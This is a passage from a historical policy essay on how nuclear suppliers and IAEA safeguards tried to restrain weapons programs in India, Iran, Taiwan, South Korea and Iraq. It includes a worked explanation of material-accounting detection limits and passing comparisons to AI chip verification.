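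In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which exempted cooperation with India from some requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, chiefly comprehensive safeguards. The exemption lapses if India conducts another nuclear test. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, agreed to its own exception in September 2008, and Bush signed the law approving the bilateral agreement on October 8. Under the American draft for the group's exception, each exporting government would judge for itself whether India was still keeping its commitments, which gave competing suppliers some room to be lenient.

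### Nuclear trade with India since 2008

India has imported uranium and fuel more easily than American reactors. Its 2010 liability law allowed a plant operator to seek compensation from suppliers after an accident, which discouraged American companies from completing sales. India also negotiated protection against another interruption in fuel supply like the one at Tarapur. According to the text published by the Government of India, the agreement that specifies "non-explosive purposes" also provides for a reserve of fuel in case supplies stop. The reserve reduces the leverage a supplier gains from controlling the next delivery.

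Canada returned as a supplier after signing an *Agreement for Co-operation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* with India in 2010. Canada's nuclear regulator arranged with India's Department of Atomic Energy to ensure that Canadian exports go only to facilities under IAEA safeguards, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission finalizes co-operation agreement with India*. A more recent deal will supply uranium for India's heavy-water power reactors, as the country aims for 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047. The Global Security Review warns that India could divert the uranium to weapons, as it did with plutonium from CIRUS. Diversion would now be harder, because inspectors can check the imported uranium and the reactors that use it. They cannot inspect India's military reactors, which can run on uranium mined in India.

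## Iran: American training and a research reactor before the revolution

The dispute with India was over what a promise of peaceful use meant, whereas in Iran the government that had accepted the American terms fell in 1979. The hostile government that replaced it took over a research reactor and fuel supplied by the United States, along with a group of American-trained engineers.

### A five-megawatt reactor and 46 students

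The United States and Iran signed their agreement on March 5, 1957, and it entered into force two years later, according to a catalog record of *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses*. In 1959 the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, founded a nuclear research center at the University of Tehran. An analyst quoted by Wesolowsky (2015) thought the United States had signed partly for business reasons, since Iran was considering a vast power program and would presumably buy American equipment. This explanation fits the 1970s better than 1957, when the Shah had not yet set out plans for power reactors.

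The United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor in 1967. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)* gives its heat output as 5 megawatts and its original fuel as 5.58 kilograms of HEU, less than a quarter of a significant quantity. The United States also supplied hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. Iran was to produce medical isotopes in them, but chemists can also use them to reprocess small amounts of irradiated uranium. The reactor can make at most 600 grams of plutonium a year, about one-fifteenth of what CIRUS in India could make. At that rate, Iran would need more than 13 years to accumulate one significant quantity.

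Iran faced stricter inspection than India had at CIRUS. Under a 1969 agreement among the United States, Iran and the IAEA, the agency took over the checks on American exports to Iran. Iran had also signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it opened for signature, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on May 15, 1974, three days before India's nuclear test.

Iran paid for training as well. In the mid-1970s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to teach 23 Iranian students in a special two-year nuclear engineering program and another 23 the following year, according to Bergen's *MIT Student Coalition Attacks Nuclear Training for Iranians*. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2007), reported that Iran would pay more than half a million dollars for extra professors and classrooms. Each student agreed to work for at least two years at the Atomic Energy Organization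 of Iran, the government agency in charge of the country's nuclear program. MIT students voted against the arrangement in a referendum, and the faculty debated it at three meetings, but it went ahead.

### Talks over power reactors and reprocessing

In 1974 the Shah set a goal of roughly 23,000 megawatts of nuclear electricity, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. He negotiated with France and West Germany and wanted eight reactors from the United States. In declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2009), Defense Department officials noted that the plants would give Iran the capability to produce hundreds of nuclear weapons. State Department officials feared that if the Shah fell, dissidents or terrorists might seize bomb material, or "an aggressive successor to the Shah" might want nuclear weapons to dominate the region.

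American officials still wanted the sale because the United States was heading into a recession and the Shah was an important ally. In April 1975 the Ford administration decided to open negotiations by requiring Iran to get American approval before reprocessing any fuel supplied by the United States. The administration would be more willing to approve if several countries ran the reprocessing plant together. As a fallback, it would accept a plant in Iran if the foreign supplier of the technology took a full part in running it.

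The Shah objected that these terms conflicted with Iran's sovereignty and that France and West Germany would never ask for them. West Germany's agreement with Iran indeed did not prevent reprocessing there, and Kissinger complained about this to the German ambassador.

American negotiators then proposed to buy back the used fuel for money or new reactor fuel. Iran would keep a theoretical right to reprocess as a last resort, but Kissinger intended to buy the fuel back every time. The price of plutonium might rise after Iran had sold its used fuel, so the Americans considered compensating it for the loss. Iran also wanted a guaranteed fuel supply, which the administration could not promise because the NRC had to review each shipment and could block it.

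Akbar Etemad, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, announced in February 1977 that Iran had given up the idea of a national reprocessing plant. A draft agreement of May 1978 barred Iran from reprocessing or enriching American-supplied uranium unless both governments agreed. The draft allowed Iran to store its used fuel at home or in the United States or, under some conditions, to send it to a country such as Britain or France for reprocessing. In return, Washington promised to treat Iran no worse than other customers.

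The 1978 draft no longer included the option to buy back used fuel, so it gave less protection against the aggressive successor that officials had worried about in 1974. A new government could ignore an American veto and seize fuel stored in Iran, whereas a buyback would have removed the fuel from the country. Officials initialed the agreement in the summer of 1978, but the revolution began before either government signed it, so its protections were never tested.

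### What the new government inherited

After the revolution, the United States stopped supplying HEU for the Tehran reactor. The West German company Kraftwerk Union stopped work on the Bushehr power station in July 1979 because Iran had not paid, according to PBS's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010). Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the new Supreme Leader, called nuclear weapons un-Islamic and dismantled most of the Shah's program, but the Tehran reactor survived, according to The New York Review of Books. Physics Today's *Iranian Nuclear Scientists Studied in U.S* (2007) reports that some of the MIT students returned to Iran.

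The United States gave up its main leverage when it cut off the fuel, and Iran found other suppliers. In 1987 Argentina agreed to provide a new core for the Tehran reactor for $5.5 million. Argentina converted the reactor to fuel enriched to just under 20 percent and supplied 115.8 kilograms of uranium under safeguards. The new fuel contained about four times as much uranium-235 as the American fuel, but Iran would have had to enrich it further for a practical weapon. China helped Iran open a research center at Isfahan in 1984 and supplied a training reactor the next year.

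The safeguards agreement bound the Iranian state, so it remained in force after the change of government. Iran still conducted undeclared experiments between 1988 and 1992, irradiating pellets in the American-supplied reactor and reprocessing them to separate plutonium. The IAEA learned of the experiments about a decade later, and the treaty gave it the legal standing to demand an explanation.

American limits on quantity were more effective. In 1977 Iran asked for another 20.2 kilograms of HEU to refuel the Tehran reactor and increase its power. The State Department held up the request, partly because the agreement allowed only 6 kilograms and partly because Washington had become more worried about HEU abroad. The American embassy's second-ranking diplomat warned that the delay might make the United States look like an unreliable supplier. If Washington had sent the fuel, the revolutionary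 government could have inherited almost 26 kilograms of HEU, close to one significant quantity.

The eight American power reactors never reached Iran either. Four years of talks over reprocessing terms kept them out of the country until the revolution, though officials had not prolonged the talks as a precaution against one. When a government falls, its successor may ignore its promises, and the supplier may have nothing left to withhold. The amount of dangerous material already in the country then matters most. Even the original 5.58 kilograms was still in Iran in 2006, according to the Chicago Tribune's *U.S. provided nuke reactor and uranium* (2006), because American teams that recover HEU need the host government's cooperation.

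### Centrifuges from the Khan network

Iran's route to bomb material turned out to be enrichment, using technology that came mainly from Pakistan. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall. Each machine separates the two kinds of uranium only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through many of them in sequence.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home in the 1970s. After helping Pakistan enrich uranium for its own weapons, Khan sold the technology abroad through a network of middlemen. In 1993 Iran allegedly paid the network $3 million for 500 unassembled P-1 centrifuges and design information for the more advanced P-2, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iran Nuclear Facilities*.

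None of the American terms would have prevented this purchase. The 1978 draft restricted enrichment only for uranium supplied by the United States, and Iran could run Pakistani-designed centrifuges on uranium from elsewhere. American negotiators had focused mostly on plutonium, which seemed the more likely danger after India's test. Only the comprehensive safeguards agreement covered the centrifuges' output, and it depended on Iran declaring its plants. Under the original rules, Iran did not have to submit a new plant's design until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

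### Fuel for the Tehran reactor as a reason to enrich

By 2009 the Tehran reactor was running out of its Argentine fuel. Iran could enrich uranium to the low levels that power reactors use, but the research reactor needed fuel enriched to nearly 20 percent. In October 2009 the IAEA drew up an exchange in which Iran would hand over most of its low-enriched uranium, and Russia and France would turn it into fuel for the reactor. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tehran Research Reactor* reports that Iran agreed to the deal and then rejected it, and that later attempts also failed.

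The exchange would have kept the reactor running and removed most of the uranium that Iran could have enriched further. Iran announced instead that it would make the fuel itself, and in February 2010 it began enriching to about 20 percent. This was a much larger step toward a weapon than it might seem, because reaching 20 percent takes most of the separation work needed for weapons-grade uranium.

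Iran did need fuel, because it used the reactor to make medical isotopes and could no longer buy fuel from its original supplier. But that need doesn't explain how much uranium it went on to enrich. The Argentine delivery of 115.8 kilograms had lasted until about 2010. By June 2025, Iran had an estimated 184.1 kilograms enriched to up to 20 percent and another 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, a level the Tehran reactor does not use.

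### How much American help contributed

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that civilian aid indirectly strengthened Iran's weapons program. He points to the reactor, its fuel and the hot cells, and especially to the secret plutonium experiments that used the reactor. The strongest support for his argument is the training of Iranian personnel. Ali Vaez, an Iran analyst, told NPR in an interview carried by Illinois Public Media that most of those who returned and started running the nuclear program had trained at MIT. Vaez put Iran's payment to the university at $20 million, far more than The Tech reported, though the two figures may cover different things.

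However, the American contribution looks small beside what Iran obtained later. The reactor made little plutonium, and its fuel was not enough for a bomb. The centrifuges came from the Khan network, and Iranian engineers built the plants that produced the uranium enriched to 60 percent. Argentina, China and Russia supplied civilian help after the United States left, and Russia eventually finished Bushehr. The IAEA gave Iran $15 million in technical assistance between 1997 and 2007, partly with American money. The Shah could also have bought training elsewhere; Etemad, for example, had studied in Switzerland.

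The argument that American help contributed little to Iran's nuclear program is stronger for material and enrichment technology than for training. Training probably mattered more because it gave Iran experienced managers and engineers who could later absorb foreign technology. But nuclear engineering degrees did not teach Iranians to build centrifuges, and Vaez's observation about who ran the program does not show that it would have failed without those people. The Tehran reactor also gave Iran a plausible civilian reason to enrich uranium to 20 percent. Iran later enriched to 60 percent without that reason, which suggests that the reason was useful but not essential.

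Iran has always said its nuclear program is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organized weapons program until 2003, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

### Strikes, war and missing uranium

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its enrichment and stockpile in return for sanctions relief. Byrne and Burr (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, compare the dispute with the talks of the 1970s, when Iranian and American officials argued over many of the same issues. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

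On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day Israel began bombing Iran. The United States joined on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of the stockpile, for June 13, 2025. If all 440.9 kilograms were at 60 percent, they would contain

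440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235,

or about ten and a half significant quantities. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. It has since been unable to establish how much remains or where it is, although Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February 2026 that the agency and Western powers believed most of it was intact.

A second war began on February 28, 2026, with further American and Israeli attacks, some on nuclear sites. In June American officials read journalists a draft memorandum that would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). By November the talks were deadlocked, and Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched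 Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports.

The IAEA said in its November 13, 2026 report that it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Their only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr, which was undamaged. Iran argues that its attackers could use information from inspections to choose targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances.

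The June 2025 strikes left the Tehran Research Reactor undamaged. As of June 2026, the IAEA could not monitor its hot cells or confirm whether anyone was reprocessing there.

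## Taiwan and South Korea: weapons work stopped by a supplier's pressure

The United States lost most of its influence over Iran's nuclear program when Iran's government changed and fuel deliveries stopped. Taiwan and South Korea remained friendly, kept buying American reactors and fuel, and relied on the United States for their defense. Both worked toward nuclear weapons in the 1970s. American pressure stopped the work in both places, though Taiwan later started again.

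### Taiwan's Canadian reactor

Taiwan began its weapons program in the 1960s to keep pace with China, according to *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* (Cheung). Canada sold it a research reactor of the same model as India's CIRUS. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) reports from declassified documents that in November 1972 American intelligence analysts estimated the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. They thought Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a device but doubted it would do either, because a bomb might provoke China and alienate the United States. President Nixon's visit to Beijing nine months earlier had given Taiwan a new reason to doubt American protection.

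Taiwan also needed a reprocessing plant, and in October 1973 American officials learned that it had approached Belgian and French companies. A visiting American team warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and Taiwan's foreign minister replied that the government had "definitely dropped" the idea. By mid-1976 Taiwan was again talking to European firms. Ambassador Leonard Unger demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island, and within days the government promised in writing to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing."

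That promise lasted about four months. In January 1977 the State Department learned that the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, which ran the reactor, was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. Then an official, most likely an IAEA inspector, told an American counterpart about an unsafeguarded exit port in the reactor's fuel pond. Operators could have removed fuel through it unobserved, although nobody found that they had.

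In March 1977 the Carter administration gave Taiwan a much longer list of demands. Taiwan had to

- put all its present and future nuclear facilities under its cooperation agreement with the United States;
- end any work leading to weapons-usable material, including enrichment, and give up heavy-water production;
- suspend the reactor and transfer all its plutonium to the United States;
- avoid any activity that consultation with Washington showed to be useful for a nuclear explosive.

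These terms were far stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows enrichment and reprocessing under inspection. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted them in April. Taiwan closed a laboratory that could separate small amounts of plutonium. It also shut the reactor down and told all but a few of the institute's officials that this was routine maintenance. The plutonium that Washington wanted back included some it had supplied, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*.

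Washington allowed the reactor to restart under conditions on used fuel, safeguards and research. In the summer of 1978, another American team found signs of secret enrichment work at a military research institute. Chiang, by then president, complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate." He still gave a new written assurance, this time covering enrichment and heavy water as well as reprocessing.

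In the 1980s Taiwan again tried to build a secret plutonium-separation facility. The institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, was passing information to the CIA and defected to the United States in January 1988. American officials then visited the institute and found hot cells that violated the earlier understandings, though Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. The Reagan administration insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cells and close the reactor, and that President Lee Teng-hui sign another pledge to give up weapons research. An index of declassified documents from ISCAP (2014), an American panel that hears appeals over secrecy, lists cables from June 1988 on moving heavy water from Taiwan to the United States. Without heavy water, Taiwan could not run this type of reactor on natural uranium even if it broke the new pledge.

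### A French reprocessing plant for South Korea

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a secret weapons effort called Project 890 in the early 1970s. Nixon had decided in 1970 to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country, and historians cited in Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017) treat that decision as a main cause. South Korea first asked American and Japanese companies for reprocessing technology, but Washington objected. South Korea turned to France in May 1972 and signed a contract for a pilot plant with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles in April 1975, according to Choi and Lee's *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (2024).

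The plant would have been legal. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that spring, mainly because Canada made this a condition of selling it a power reactor. Jang finds that American pressure was "less decisive." In September 1975 the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the plant. South Korean officials called it a training facility, said American inspectors would be welcome, and asked why Washington tolerated a much larger plant in Japan.

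American officials calculated that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, or two and a half significant quantities. When they put this figure to South Korea's ambassador, who had argued that the plant was too small to matter for weapons, he conceded that the point was "devastating." Myron Kratzer, a senior State Department official, told another South Korean visitor that the main worry was having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all, rather than whether safeguards would work, since a government that left the treaty would still have the plant.

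South Korea refused to cancel the reprocessing plant contract in September 1975 and again in October. In December, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the embassy to take the matter directly to Park. In his telegram, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), Kissinger also required South Korea to agree to cancel before the United States would discuss details of more nuclear help, such as a reactor fuel factory. He feared that Seoul would otherwise gain new American commitments while only postponing the plant. South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976.

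### Fuel, credit, other suppliers and the alliance

The United States controlled fuel mainly through the consent right. It claimed that its agreement with South Korea gave it a veto over reprocessing used fuel from American-supplied reactors, and Seoul accepted this interpretation in the summer of 1975. Canada negotiated a similar veto for the reactors it supplied. South Korea would therefore have needed permission from Washington or Ottawa to reprocess fuel from any of these reactors at the French plant. The vetoes made it harder for Seoul to argue that the plant had a civilian purpose, though a government set on building a bomb could have ignored them.

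The United States could also have withheld new fuel, and officials considered how far to use this leverage. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* noted that cancelling the plant would improve the chances of a fuel license for Kori-1, South Korea's first American-built power reactor. But *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), the plan State Department officials sent Kissinger in November, ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts. South Korea still had to consider the possibility of a cutoff, but Washington did not plan to threaten one.

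The explicit threat concerned credit. South Korea had asked the US Export-Import Bank for a $132 million loan and another $117 million in credits and guarantees to buy a second American reactor, Kori-2, according to an intelligence report published by the National Security Archive. Habib and Lord proposed to warn Seoul that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for all $249 million. The warning was credible because congressional committees had already said they would probably refuse the money unless South Korea gave up the plant. Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that public credit had been essential to the Korean reactor program from the start because private banks had shown no interest.

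The threat to credit did not persuade South Korea by itself. Ambassador Richard Sneider warned in September that the loan was in danger, but South Korea still refused in October. Habib and Lord thought Seoul was partly bluffing and expected the United States to back down. They acknowledged that American leverage was weaker because South Korea could turn to other suppliers. French companies were already discussing reactor sales.

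France and Canada therefore mattered a great deal. A French official had told the Americans there "wasn't much money in reprocessing sales" and that France would accept cancellation if someone compensated the company. But France's atomic energy commission kept preparing to deliver. In December 1975 the company told a South Korean official that President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was withholding approval because of doubts about South Korea's peaceful intentions. Canada was also delaying its reactor agreement. Choi and Lee argue that South Korea gave up when it realized France would not deliver. They connect Giscard's position to French hopes for American missile and computer technology, so Washington may have achieved this result partly through concessions to France.

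This account helps explain why South Korea refused in October and gave way in January. But Kissinger ordered the approach to Park during the same weeks, so it is unclear from the timing which of the two was decisive. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reports that South Korean documents released in 2008 attribute Park's decision to strong American opposition. Kissinger gave the allies more credit. According to HNN's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, he agreed with Canada's foreign minister that together they had dealt the program a "knockout blow."

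Military protection was the most valuable thing the United States could withhold, but also the hardest to threaten to withdraw. Park told The Washington Post in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella, so a threat to remove it would have given him a better reason to build a bomb. Habib and Lord specifically excluded threats to the security relationship. Their talking points did imply that the relationship was at risk, saying that cancelling the plant was important for "sustaining our overall bilateral relationship." President Gerald Ford also assured Seoul that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay. The weapons remained until 1991, according to Lind and Press (2025).

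### Whether the alliance did the work

One could object that the alliance explains both outcomes and the nuclear agreements explain very little. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk describes Cold War alliances as "transactional," since allies had to give up nuclear ambitions to get protection. National Security Council staff came close to this view in 1975, when they warned that losing the French plant would not remove South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a weapon. Hayes and Moon report in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* that Park suspended the weapons program only in December 1976, and that some work continued afterward, partly in response to American troop withdrawals. India had American fuel at Tarapur but no American alliance, and it refused comprehensive safeguards.

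The best reply is that the nuclear relationship gave Washington threats it could carry out. With North Korean forces across the border, Park would have had good reason to doubt that the United States would abandon South Korea over one pilot plant. Withdrawing a reactor loan was proportionate and did not weaken South Korea's defenses. The agreements also gave American officials grounds for specific demands, such as a veto over particular fuel or access to a particular laboratory.

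Taiwan provides some evidence for this reply. The United States ended formal relations with Taipei in 1979 and let the mutual defense treaty expire, but American nuclear teams kept visiting. When West German companies wanted to join Taiwanese reactor projects in 1980, American officials drafted conditions that would have extended Taiwan's earlier assurances to the German equipment. Even in 1988, Washington was able to get the reactor closed. The test is imperfect, since Taiwan continued to depend on American arms and political support. The alliance, or what remained of it, probably accounted for most of the pressure, and the nuclear agreements gave Washington a way to apply it. Records of some important meetings in December 1975 were still closed when Burr published the Korean documents, so this account may be missing private threats to Park.

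### What inspections could not settle

South Korea had no plant for inspectors to visit, and the dispute was about what Park intended. The American embassy reported in July 1974 that it had only a "visceral feeling" that defense planners wanted nuclear weapons. By autumn, American officials had a report that Park had told Korean journalists about an order to build atomic bombs by 1977, and a French diplomat had confirmed the reprocessing talks. The State Department's science bureau still thought the evidence was ambiguous, and it questioned how hard Washington could press a treaty member over a small plant that appeared consistent with peaceful use. Other officials were more confident that Park wanted at least the ability to make a weapon at short notice.

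Inspectors in Taiwan found useful clues, but they could not tell from the exit port whether anyone had removed fuel or planned to. Inspectors also have no plutonium to count in hot cells that have not yet separated any. Chang could report on the project before it reached that stage. The United States could then check his report on site because its experts had been visiting the institute for years. Those visits might have missed the hot cells without an informant, and Washington would have had to confront Taiwan on a defector's word if it had lacked access.

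### South Korea's consent arrangements since 2015

The United States still has a consent right over South Korean fuel. Under current law, Kerr and Nikitin explain, a partner must guarantee that it will get U.S. approval before enriching or reprocessing American-supplied material, or material produced with American-supplied facilities. A Carnegie Endowment article from March 2015 described South Korea's nuclear program as "inextricably linked" to America's, so the right covers much of what Seoul might want to do.

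The two governments revised their agreement in 2015. The new version set up a high-level commission in which they can discuss reprocessing and enrichment, but South Korea still needs written American consent before it starts enriching. Choi and Lee describe the agreement as allowing reprocessing and enrichment up to 20 percent, which makes it sound more permissive than it is.

Washington moved closer to giving that consent in November 2025. In a joint fact sheet issued after the two presidents met, the United States supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the existing agreement and American law. The fact sheet did not itself grant permission. The United States also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. Their fuel would need a separate legal basis, because 123 agreements bar the use of supplied material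 for any military purpose.

Seoul has a stronger commercial case than it did in 1975, when it was still building its first power reactors, because it now runs a large nuclear industry and exports reactors. But its security worries remain. North Korea's leader has reaffirmed a commitment to "irreversible" nuclear status, according to NCAFP (2026). An enrichment plant would also make South Korea less dependent on foreign fuel, which would reduce some of the leverage that Washington used against Park.

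### When a supplier's leverage works

A supplier's leverage depends first on how easily the buyer can go elsewhere. Washington could not reliably stop the South Korean plant until France held back and Canada linked its own reactor sale to the outcome. Iran found Argentine fuel after the American supply ended, and India turned to the Soviet Union for heavy water. Coordinating suppliers can be expensive, since each has to give up sales and may want something in return.

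Pressure also works only while the buyer still needs something from the supplier. South Korea wanted finance for its next reactor, and both it and Taiwan needed fuel for years ahead. India had no such need because it could fuel CIRUS itself. Washington also intervened in South Korea before the French company had built anything. If the reprocessing plant had already been running, the United States would have been asking Park to give up a working source of plutonium.

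Finally, the supplier has to be willing to use its leverage against a friend. Kissinger hesitated in the summer of 1975, and aides suspected he was reluctant to put undue pressure on "an already uncertain ally." Sneider had argued since the spring for a "direct, early, and firm" approach. In Taiwan, American officials returned with new demands each time an assurance proved unreliable. They had been less persistent with Israel. Habib and Lord recalled in their memo that Israeli restrictions had seriously weakened American inspections of the Dimona reactor, and that the United States eventually stopped inspecting to avoid being associated with Israel's use of the reactor.

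## Iraq: what inspectors checked and what they missed

The United States had far less leverage over Iraq than over Taiwan or South Korea, because Iraq bought its reactors from the Soviet Union and France and did not depend on Washington for its defense. Other governments relied mainly on IAEA inspectors to check whether Iraq was keeping its promises. The inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear site throughout the 1980s but did not find its secret effort to enrich uranium. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that Iraq spent more than $1 billion on that effort during those years.

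### From a declaration to the Security Council

Under a comprehensive agreement, safeguards start with what the state itself reports (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The government lists every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites, and sends the IAEA the design of each one. Inspectors compare the design with the building, during construction and afterward, to make sure the layout does not make it easy to hide a violation.

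Plant operators then keep accounts of their nuclear material, and the government forwards these accounts to the agency. In Japan, an organization called NMCC processes for the government the initial report, reports of each inventory change, periodic balances and lists of the stock on hand.

Inspectors check the accounts on site by counting items, weighing containers, using radiation detectors and sending samples to laboratories. They cannot measure everything precisely. A quick check of many containers will show whether a few are nearly empty, and a precise check of a random sample can show whether someone has taken a little from many. If the operator has removed some material from 20 of a store's 200 containers, inspectors who pick 21 at random have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. Doubling the sample to 42 raises the chance only to about 99 percent. For the most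 sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection.

Seals and cameras reduce the number of measurements inspectors must repeat. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records whether anyone has moved it. If both are undisturbed, the last measurement still holds.

The agency times its checks by how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, lists the standard goals for detecting the loss of one significant quantity: one month for separated plutonium or fresh HEU, three months for material still in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium.

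When the figures do not agree, the IAEA asks the state for an explanation, measures again or requests special access. The Board of Governors, made up of member governments, can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. It can do so when the agency cannot verify peaceful use, even without proof that the state is building a weapon. In practice, Baker notes, the agency seems to report a state only when it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties, and the agency itself can do little more than suspend its assistance, ask for the return of supplied material and suspend the state's membership privileges.

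### Why the accounts never balance exactly

At the end of each accounting period, the operator takes stock and works out the "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Take an invented reprocessing plant that starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 in used fuel, ships 980 and finds 64 at the end:

50 + 1,000 − 980 − 64 = 6 kg.

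Those 6 kilograms may never have existed. Operators have to estimate much of the plutonium in such a plant because it is dissolved in acid, stuck to equipment or mixed with waste, whereas AI chips can be counted one by one. If the typical error is 1 percent of the plutonium passing through the plant, or 10 kilograms here, an honest operator would often report a gap of 6 kilograms, and in other years a surplus.

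The inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If errors follow the usual bell curve, an alarm set at 1.645 times the typical error, or about 16 kilograms, goes off falsely in 5 percent of balances. A real loss must exceed that level by the same margin again to set off the alarm 95 percent of the time. The smallest loss that the accounts can reliably reveal is then

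2 × 1.645 × 0.01 × 1,000 kg ≈ 33 kg,

or about four significant quantities. A plant that handles 100 kilograms a year with equally good instruments could detect a loss of 3.3 kilograms. The difficulty comes from the size of the plant, and more careful inspectors could not remove it.

Lyman cites a 1990 calculation of this kind by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. With a 1 percent error and one stocktaking a year, the threshold was 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. By the same formula, monthly stocktaking would lower it to about 20 kilograms, still more than two bombs' worth, and would interrupt production far more often.

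Real plants have reported gaps of this size. In January 2003, Japanese government scientists said the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977. Three months later the government revised the figure to 59 kilograms, blamed a computational error and ruled out theft, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The government attributed most of the difference to plutonium in waste and to radioactive decay. Lyman doubts anyone could know those amounts so precisely.

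Accounting catches large losses, but sometimes late. At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The plant's safeguards staff were the first to notice a problem, in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. A government that wanted the plutonium for a weapon could make a lot of progress in eight months, so inspectors at large plants also rely on seals, cameras and monitoring equipment.

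### What each kind of agreement can establish

The oldest safeguards, such as India's at Tarapur, cover particular items, and inspectors can establish only that those items are in peaceful use.

Under comprehensive agreements, which the IAEA began to conclude in the early 1970s, inspectors can establish that all the material a state has declared is still where it should be. People disagreed about whether inspectors could also look for undeclared material. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a history of the standard text, the agency had the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards covered "all" material in peaceful activities. But some American former inspectors said publicly that they could verify only what a state had declared, and until 1991 the system worked that way in practice.

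The Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. A state that adopts it must report more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and must admit inspectors to places such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, usually on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. If the state says it cannot provide access to a particular place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request another way.

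The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect these differences. For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions about 175 states. It found that all nuclear material in 75 of them had remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The broader conclusion can take years even when a state has accepted the protocol. Baker found that in 2021 the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

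### Reactors under inspection, enrichment in secret

Iraq acquired a small research reactor from the Soviet Union in 1962 and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In 1976 it bought two more reactors from France. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* gives the heat output of the larger one, Osirak, as 40 megawatts, the same as India's CIRUS reactor. All three reactors were under safeguards at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. An Italian company supplied a plutonium-handling laboratory that was not under safeguards. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, had already described the French purchase as "the first Arab attempt at nuclear arming."

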